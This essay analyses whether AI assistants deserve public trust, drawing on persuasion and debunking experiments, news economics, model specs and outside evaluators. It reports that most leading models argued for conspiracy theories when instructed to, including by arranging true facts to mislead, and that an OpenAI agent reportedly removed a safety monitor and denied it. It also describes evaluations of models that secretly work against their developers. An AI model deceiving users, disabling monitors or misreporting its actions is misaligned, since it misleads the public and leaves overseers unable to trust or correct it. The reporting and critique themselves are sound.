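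In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper, though the problems appear not to be serious. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public data. The corrected data from Costello, Pennycook and Rand, posted in September, cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190 and still show a reduction of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

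Later experiments suggest that the method persuades people mainly through facts and evidence, whoever presents them. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the method still worked in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found that it also works when people think they are talking to a human.

The method works less well on new events, when there are few facts to present. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested it within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about seven points more than in a control group, roughly half the usual effect. The conversations still did better than a printed list of the known facts. The evidence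 for lasting benefits was mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life were less suspicious of the official story of a second attempt two months later, but discussing Kirk's death had no detectable effect on beliefs about a later attack on a Michigan church.

### The same method can spread falsehoods

In the experiments above, the researchers told the model to argue for the truth. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) gave some models the opposite instruction. They randomly assigned 3,996 Americans, each unsure about some conspiracy theory, to a model that argued either for or against it. The table shows the changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The models had permission to lie except in the third row.

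| Model | Argued against the theory | Argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

AI models were not consistently better at persuading people of the truth than of a false theory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote the theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to mislead. So a company can build a model that resists such instructions, but most leading models in early 2026 followed them.

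People in the first experiment could not tell from the conversation that anything was wrong. Those who heard the misleading case rated its arguments stronger than the other group rated the honest arguments, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its power to mislead by about two-thirds. The rest of the effect came largely from true statements arranged to suggest something false, which fact-checkers would miss if they checked each sentence separately. For example, a model can truthfully tell someone worried about "chemtrails" that governments have seeded clouds to make rain, without adding that cloud seeding has nothing to do with the trails behind airliners.

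Some of the results are more encouraging. In the first experiment, when a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief in the theory ended up nearly six points lower than at the start. Outside an experiment, though, no one arranges such a correction. Misleading conversations also had little effect on what people said they would post on social media, while honest ones made them much less willing to post in favour of the theory.

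People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever way the model argued, though frequent users were harder to persuade. If trust has the same effect in ordinary life, wider trust would make assistants better at both correcting and creating false beliefs.

### More facts, less accuracy

Models can also change people's political opinions, which are harder to judge for accuracy than conspiracy theories because there is often no right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about a political issue. They randomly assigned the models persuasive strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's morals, or giving facts and evidence.

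Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on information, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the message to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

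The more persuasive conversations were also less accurate. When researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions produced about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The falsehoods don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more convincing. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. Companies that train a model to win people over could therefore make it less accurate, even if nobody wanted it to lie.

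Speed gives AI much of its advantage over human persuaders. In later experiments, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models against 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the models shifted them by 4.6 points more. A typical debater took 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. Against debaters who had since been coached, a model lost its lead when the researchers limited it to human speed and length.

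In another of the 2026 experiments, models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. So models can influence people's behaviour as well as their survey answers.

Nobody knows how much of this happens outside experiments. The participants were paid, and most people don't choose to argue about housing policy with an AI. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a survey in which only 9% of respondents planned to use language models to research the 2026 midterm elections. But an assistant may not need a long argument to influence people. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) had an AI agree with people's opinions half the time. After reading its responses, people agreed with it 65% of the time.

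### Will people come to think alike?

Language models make people's writing more alike. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which AI help reduced the variety of what people wrote, and in which AI-generated ideas improved individual pieces of creative work while changing the diversity of ideas across the group. A good plot from an assistant helps someone writing a short story, but a magazine editor who receives 200 stories with that plot has less variety to choose from.

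People's opinions may also converge, but this is still a forecast, and the evidence is mixed. Commercial pressure probably works against a single shared view. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people used assistants with various opinions. They preferred assistants that shared their opinions, and found them more trustworthy and competent. If companies give users what they like, millions of people could each end up in a private echo chamber instead of sharing one official view.

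*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) simulated how opinions spread through groups. It found that neutral models influenced a group's opinions the least and models personalised to each user influenced them the most. Neutral models had more influence when a group's members already resembled one another. The paper offers these findings about simulated people as hypotheses to test.

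How an assistant is designed may matter more than the model behind it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes an experiment in which small groups of people discussed controversial political topics while an AI suggested messages they could send. As the title indicates, such suggestions can make people less likely to sort themselves into groups that agree. The same model could power an assistant that helps people talk to opponents or one that tells everybody what to think.

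The harm from convergence would also depend on the subject. It would be an improvement if everyone accepted that vaccines don't cause autism. But a society in which everyone hears the same three arguments about the death penalty might miss a fourth that would have changed some minds.

### Losing the skill to check

A more accurate assistant gives its users less practice at finding mistakes. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes. If one answer in ten is wrong, a user finds a mistake after an average of 50 minutes of checking. If one in 200 is wrong, it takes nearly 17 hours. Most people would sensibly stop checking, and they might be out of practice when an important answer needed it.

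Marchal and colleagues at Google warn of "cognitive deskilling" as people hand more of their thinking to AI. This forecast is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence yet that people who use assistants become worse at checking claims. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers and other professionals in 2025, and those with more confidence in AI reported doing less critical thinking when they used it. The survey relied on self-reports, and doing less critical thinking on a task doesn't mean losing the ability to do it.

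Doctors may become worse at spotting disease on their own after they start using AI to help. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to help them find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22.4% a few months afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. Still, the doctors were experienced, and looking for polyps on a screen is somewhat like checking an AI's answer for errors, though the skills differ.

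If people stopped checking a widely trusted assistant's answers, it would matter to other users as well as to them. As on Wikipedia, a few good checkers could protect everyone else, as long as they can report what they find and the company acts on it.

### Who will pay for the reporting?

An assistant can summarise a council meeting only if somebody attended and reported on it. Suppose a newspaper spends $5,000 investigating a council's contracts, and the story brings in $6,000 from 200,000 visits at three cents each. If a third of those readers get the story from an assistant instead of visiting the site, the newspaper earns $4,000 and loses money. It may not fund the next investigation, and the assistant's users won't notice that a story is missing.

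There is some evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to websites. In Pew's browsing data from March 2025, people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap may be due to the kind of question that triggers a summary, and a website that loses a click doesn't always lose a sale.

The effect on the supply of news is more of a forecast. In *Breaking the News?*, Mattis and de Vreese (2025) reviewed 127 publications on AI and journalism and listed four main risks: greater economic pressure, lower quality, less editorial control and falling audience trust. They argue that chatbots and AI summaries could disrupt how publishers make money, but they don't measure any lost income. Newspapers were losing advertising and closing long before ChatGPT, so it will be hard to say how many closures AI has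 caused. AI companies also pay some publishers to use their work, which may help large publishers more than small-town papers.

Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI partly or fully generates about 9% of newly published American news articles. If an assistant supports an answer with an article that a similar model wrote, a reader who clicks the link may think they have found a second source, even though the article and the answer may not be independent.

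A shortage of reporting would also make assistants easier to manipulate. When a town has no newspaper, there is little to contradict a false claim about it. A BBC reporter used the same kind of data void to pass himself off as a champion hot dog eater.

### The case that assistants improve public knowledge

Several writers think AI assistants will do the public far more good than harm. In "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion" (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media gave power to ordinary people's beliefs and biases, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (wording from Roper (2026), *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's idea that these models bring people's views of reality closer together. Posts that made people angry spread on social media,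 whereas companies try to build assistants that give accurate and balanced answers.

In the *Financial Times* article *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey answers about policy and society to test how the most popular chatbots steer political conversations. All of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards moderate ones closer to expert opinion. Grok steered conversations towards the centre-right on average. UnHerd (2026) called the analysis "at best, questionable" and objected to his claims about both social media and chatbots. His test measured which way chatbots push, and a different kind of study would be needed to show whether people's views change as a result.

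The debunking experiments are better evidence because they measured beliefs before and after, and they also cover people whom ordinary corrections seldom reach. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) tested AI conversations on 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. Participants' confidence in the fraud claims fell, especially among those who had been surest. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar success with antisemitic beliefs.

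This last result is relevant to Lackey's worry about people who choose white supremacists as their authorities. An assistant gives them a source outside their group that they can question in private, without social consequences, for as long as they like. A human volunteer could do the same, but few would have the patience or know the details of every theory.

Assistants could also help laypeople question experts. A patient whose surgeon recommends a knee operation can ask an assistant what the trials found, what the alternatives are and which questions to bring to the next appointment. Goldman thought laypeople could seldom judge an expert's premises, but an assistant can explain those premises in words they understand. It could have told Bocheński whether his instructor had a good reason for choosing 5,500 feet. This benefit is plausible, but it depends on the explanation being right, which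 the patient can't easily judge either.

I find the case for assistants convincing on questions where the evidence is strong and the assistant follows it. It is less convincing as a prediction of what people will get, because researchers in the experiments told the models to argue against the user's belief, whereas commercial assistants learn to please users. Moving the public towards expert opinion also helps only if the experts are right. In the early 1960s, American newspapers trusted the government too much, and an assistant at the time would presumably have repeated the official story about spy planes, as the newspapers did.

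### Dangers that honesty and accuracy don't remove

An accurate, honest assistant wouldn't invent quotations or arrange true facts to mislead people, and its owner wouldn't sell its recommendations. This would make its persuasion much less dangerous, but a rare mistake could still reach very many people.

Suppose a state moves its voter registration deadline to an earlier date and the assistant misses the change. It is right about 999 in 1,000 such rules, and it sincerely reports the old date. If 10,000 people ask each day and a local reporter spots the error after two days, 20,000 people get the wrong date. If nobody spots it for 30 days, 300,000 do. The assistant is equally accurate and honest in both cases, so the damage depends on whether people who don't rely on it are still checking. A good assistant might reduce that checking, because reporters could lose their jobs and people who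 habitually check facts could lose the habit.

An assistant that gave everyone much the same few arguments about the death penalty would have more influence over which arguments people keep using than any newspaper editor ever had, even if its answers were completely fair.

People might also keep trusting an assistant after it lost the qualities that earned their trust. If they had learned over a decade that it was honest, they would have little reason to check it in the week when a new owner or a government changed its instructions.

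## Rules and outside checks that could make trust in AI deserved

People could rely on AI assistants more safely if someone outside the companies that make them would notice when an assistant became less accurate or less honest. Outsiders can already test the answers, but they see little of the instructions and training behind them. They could check more if the companies published more or gave them access to more.

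### The Google DeepMind framework

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google proposed a framework for making AI systems trustworthy sources of knowledge. They want an assistant to demonstrate competence, give answers that critics could disprove if they were false, and behave honestly. Records of where information came from and protected collections of human knowledge would support these qualities.

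To demonstrate competence, an assistant would have to pass expert-supervised tests in a field before its company released it for wide use there. Testing would also have to continue over time. For example, an assistant updated to name Leo XIV as the new pope should also update what it says about the Catholic Church's views. The assistants that named Francis as pope after his death would have failed an easier version of this test. Marchal and colleagues want the public to help decide how much error is too much in medicine or law, but they don't suggest a pass mark.

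Critics could disprove an answer only if the assistant explained which sources it used, how it vetted them and what would make its conclusion wrong. Such an explanation could help the patient who asked about ibuprofen without mentioning kidney disease, because a good one would warn that the answer doesn't apply to people with that condition. But a model's account of its reasoning may be plausible without matching how it reached the answer. Researchers are developing ways to look inside models and find which information decided an answer, but these methods may not work on the largest models. People may also ignore long explanations, or trust an answer more just because it comes with one.

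Honest conduct means avoiding false statements, admitting ignorance and changing one's mind when the evidence changes. Current models are often too confident and don't look for evidence against their own conclusions unless prompted. Marchal and colleagues add that AI companies increasingly make money by keeping users coming back, and that some users resent an assistant that challenges them.

With signed records, each AI system would carry a credential identifying its owner and model version and would sign what it produced, so readers could trace an article to its origin. A signature wouldn't show that the article was true. Until nearly everyone used signatures, people could also cast doubt on genuine material because it was unsigned.

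The protected collections, which the framework calls "knowledge sanctuaries", would hold scientific, historical and cultural material that people had checked. Libraries and universities would look after them. Someone would have to pay for them and decide what belongs in them. They wouldn't cover very recent events, such as last night's council meeting, so Marchal and colleagues also call for investment in journalists and other people who produce knowledge.

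Much of the framework is a list of aims, and the people who proposed it work for Google, which sells an assistant, Gemini. But the framework is specific enough that outsiders can ask Google which parts Gemini meets.

### Published rules and correction records

Newsroom safeguards mostly rely on an editor. *FAccT-Checked*, a review of research on AI in journalism (Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez, 2026), divides editorial authority into the right to decide what gets published, recognition as a legitimate source of knowledge, and responsibility for the result. A newspaper editor has all three. At an AI company, nobody reads an answer before the user does, so safeguards have to work through the model's training and instructions or through checks made afterward.

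OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's counterpart to a newspaper's code of standards. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values that include honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI publishes a log of changes, so outsiders can easily check how the rules have changed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. If the rules don't settle hard cases, critics can't easily prove a breach, which makes the rules harder to enforce.

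Outsiders have more trouble checking whether OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. OpenAI admits that they "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that, a week before the new version of the Spec came out, the company disclosed that one of its AI agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out, people can find out how well the models comply only by using them. Anyone can test some of the rules this way. For example, to check that ChatGPT takes a side only when asked, a tester could ask the same political questions with and without that request.

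No leading AI company seems to keep a public record of its assistant's false answers. OpenAI came closest in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and later explained how its tests had missed the problem. But that explanation covered a fault in the whole product rather than individual false answers. If ChatGPT gave the wrong voter registration deadline for a month, the people who had asked would probably never hear about the error.

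An AI company could correct such a mistake better than a newspaper can. It stores many of its users' conversations, so it could find people who had asked about the deadline and send them the right date. Marchal and colleagues suggest a public log of major model updates and of retractions of answers that proved false. Outsiders could test the log by reporting confirmed errors and checking how many appeared in it, and how soon. But retractions slightly lower readers' trust in a newspaper, so no AI company has much reason to be the first to publish them.

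### Advertising and changed instructions

Many newspapers keep their advertising staff away from their reporters. OpenAI's equivalent is a promise that ads will never influence ChatGPT's answers, and outsiders can partly test that promise. They could ask for advice on running shoes on free accounts that show ads and on paid accounts that don't. If an advertiser's shoes appeared in 20% of the answers on paid accounts, about 1,100 answers from each kind of account would usually be enough to detect a rate of 25% on the free ones.

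A difference between the answers from free and paid accounts might have an innocent cause, because the accounts can run on different models. A company could also favour its advertisers on every account, in which case the test would find no difference. Comparing answers from before and after a brand starts advertising would help, but only someone who can read the model's instructions and training data could be fairly sure why the answers changed. Anthropic's promise to keep ads out of Claude is easier to check, since users would see an ad, though they wouldn't see a secret payment for a recommendation.

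xAI and Anthropic have published their assistants' system prompts, which lets outsiders see when the instructions change. After Grok praised Hitler, reporters quickly found a new instruction in its published prompt. But readers have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and a company can retrain a model without changing its prompt.

The credentials that Marchal and colleagues propose could help if every answer carried a signed code for the model version and system prompt behind it. Users would then know when either had changed, and testers would know which version they had tested. Someone inside the company would still have to confirm that the codes were accurate. Without such codes, outsiders can ask the same few hundred questions every day and look for sudden shifts in the answers. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models,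 so a large unannounced shift would suggest that it had broken that promise.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies accept limits on what they publish in return for access that other outsiders don't have, whereas newspapers don't need a politician's permission to publish what they find.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". Sizov (2026), writing on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the team's six members have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built.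 METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

In November, OpenAI announced its own programme with four organisations, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four, Apollo Research and Transluce, have described their terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with those of METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

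| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can require redactions in a few agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, for four months | Whether models secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
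| Transluce at OpenAI, for six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

Redactions to outside assessments can be extensive. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just a few agreed categories. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and explain which kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

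OpenAI's programme has attracted more criticism. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the staff's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantial conversation, which would probably make an employee with bad news hesitate to get in touch.

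OpenAI told NPR that the field has no standards yet for such evaluations, and said it expects to deepen these relationships. But in early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot. As a result, Apollo might not be able to tell whether the models can act against users.

The evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they judge, as the history of credit rating agencies shows. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power and approves the staff. Goodfire, another of the four, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot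 like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Who tests the answers people get?

None of these assessments measures how accurate or fair an assistant's answers are for ordinary users. Neither does METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Google and Meta also gave METR access. It looked at whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Transluce's work comes closest, since a model that deceives its testers may deceive voters too, but that work wouldn't catch an unintentional error about a registration deadline.

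The evaluators' priorities are reasonable if they think losing control of AI could be catastrophic, but everyday accuracy is far easier to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Testers can compare an assistant's answer about a voter registration date with the official one. The public broadcasters, NewsGuard and the group behind the midterm election study all tested assistants from outside the companies.

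Outside testers could catch the most dangerous errors by regularly asking assistants important questions. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 1,000 answers will miss the problem about 37% of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). But with 700 questions a day, a tester could ask seven assistants for the voter registration deadline in each of the 50 states, in English and Spanish, and report an outdated deadline within a day.

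Outsiders can't see how the assistants answer real users, who phrase questions badly, mention their politics and have months of earlier conversations that may affect the answer. Outside evaluators could grade a random sample of real conversations, with the names removed, and publish error rates by topic and language. OpenAI has already checked real conversations for political bias, but it did the grading itself. Medical details can identify a person even without a name, so the evaluators would have to work on the company's premises under strict confidentiality rules. METR and Transluce already accept similar conditions.

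### Could AI developers enforce a professional norm?

American journalists turned objectivity into a moral rule when they had ceremonies, outsiders to define themselves against, schools, and bosses who wanted to control their staff. AI developers have some of these. Their conferences give awards, and they have many critics and rivals. Universities train many of them, but they don't all have to pass the same course or exam.

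News editors needed reporters to believe in objectivity because reporters wrote the stories. What each engineer believes matters less to AI companies, because they can train their rules into the model. This may be why OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have published rules for their models, while no comparable code binds the people who build them.

The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, tells members in its code of ethics to be honest and avoid harm. It can expel a member, but people can work in AI without belonging to it. By contrast, a state board can take away an American engineer's licence, so a licensed engineer whose boss orders something unsafe can refuse by explaining that obeying could end their career.

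On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over claims that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. The three, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). They denied mishandling sensitive information and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI accused them of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

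Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's own safety committees and advisers. No professional body could have heard the case and decided whether talking to an outside group was misconduct or a duty, and none can currently enforce a norm against an AI company.

Journalists had no effective way to enforce the norm of objectivity. Their editors' society failed to discipline even Fred Bonfils of the *Denver Post*. The norm spread anyway, partly because it suited editors and owners. Developers could probably establish a norm against inventing quotations similarly, because inaccuracy embarrasses their employers. A norm against letting advertisers influence answers would be harder to maintain, because breaking it could be very profitable.

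People who develop AI have unusual bargaining power because companies compete fiercely to hire them. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after its board fired Altman, who returned within days. But they used that power to support their boss, and many of them had a financial stake in the company. Legal protection for individual employees who report problems is also patchy. A 2025 California law protects some AI employees who report catastrophic risks, but it probably wouldn't protect someone who revealed that ads were affecting ChatGPT's advice on running shoes.

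### Self-regulation, competition, public assistants and law

Company self-regulation is the quickest option, and almost everything described so far depends on it. But companies can change course when a policy becomes expensive, as OpenAI did on ads. Defenders can reply that a public promise gives critics something to cite. NPR's critics could compare OpenAI's programme with what Altman had said two months earlier. But OpenAI started the programme on its own terms anyway, so embarrassment seems a rather weak penalty.

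Companies that break their word could lose customers to competitors. Marchal and colleagues imagine a "marketplace of epistemic models" in which people choose an assistant by its approach to knowledge. But users can see how pleasant an assistant is much more easily than how accurate it is, and in experiments they have preferred flattering assistants. Independent test results could change that, especially for hospitals and law firms, which lose money when an assistant is wrong and can afford to compare products. Competition therefore depends on outside testing, which nobody yet does routinely, and it may do little for people who just use whatever assistant is on their phone.

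A public or non-profit assistant would have less reason to flatter users or please advertisers. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. But a government might misuse an assistant it controls, and critics can point to Slovakia's public broadcaster as a warning. An assistant run by a foundation like Wikipedia's would be safer from politicians, but the foundation would struggle to match the big companies' spending, and few people would choose a worse assistant on principle. A public or non-profit assistant might not need to compete on everything, though. A state election office could offer one that answers only from the office's official pages, and voters would have good reason to prefer it when checking a registration deadline.

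Existing law gives companies uneven reasons to be accurate. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. But in 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement claim against a radio host. The court's reasons included OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the fact that the journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it. If a warning is enough to avoid liability, lawsuits will do little to make general-purpose assistants more accurate.

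New laws could demand more, but they might also let governments decide what is true. Trump's executive order on "woke AI" and the Missouri attorney general's demands for documents make this a serious objection. A law can avoid much of the problem by regulating procedures instead of opinions. It could require companies to keep dated copies of their system prompts, disclose paid influence and tell users about serious errors, and it could protect researchers who run automated tests from losing their accounts. None of this requires an official to decide whether tariffs are a good idea. A hostile official could still enforce the rules against one company and spare its rivals, so enforcement would be safer with a regulator whom politicians can't easily dismiss.
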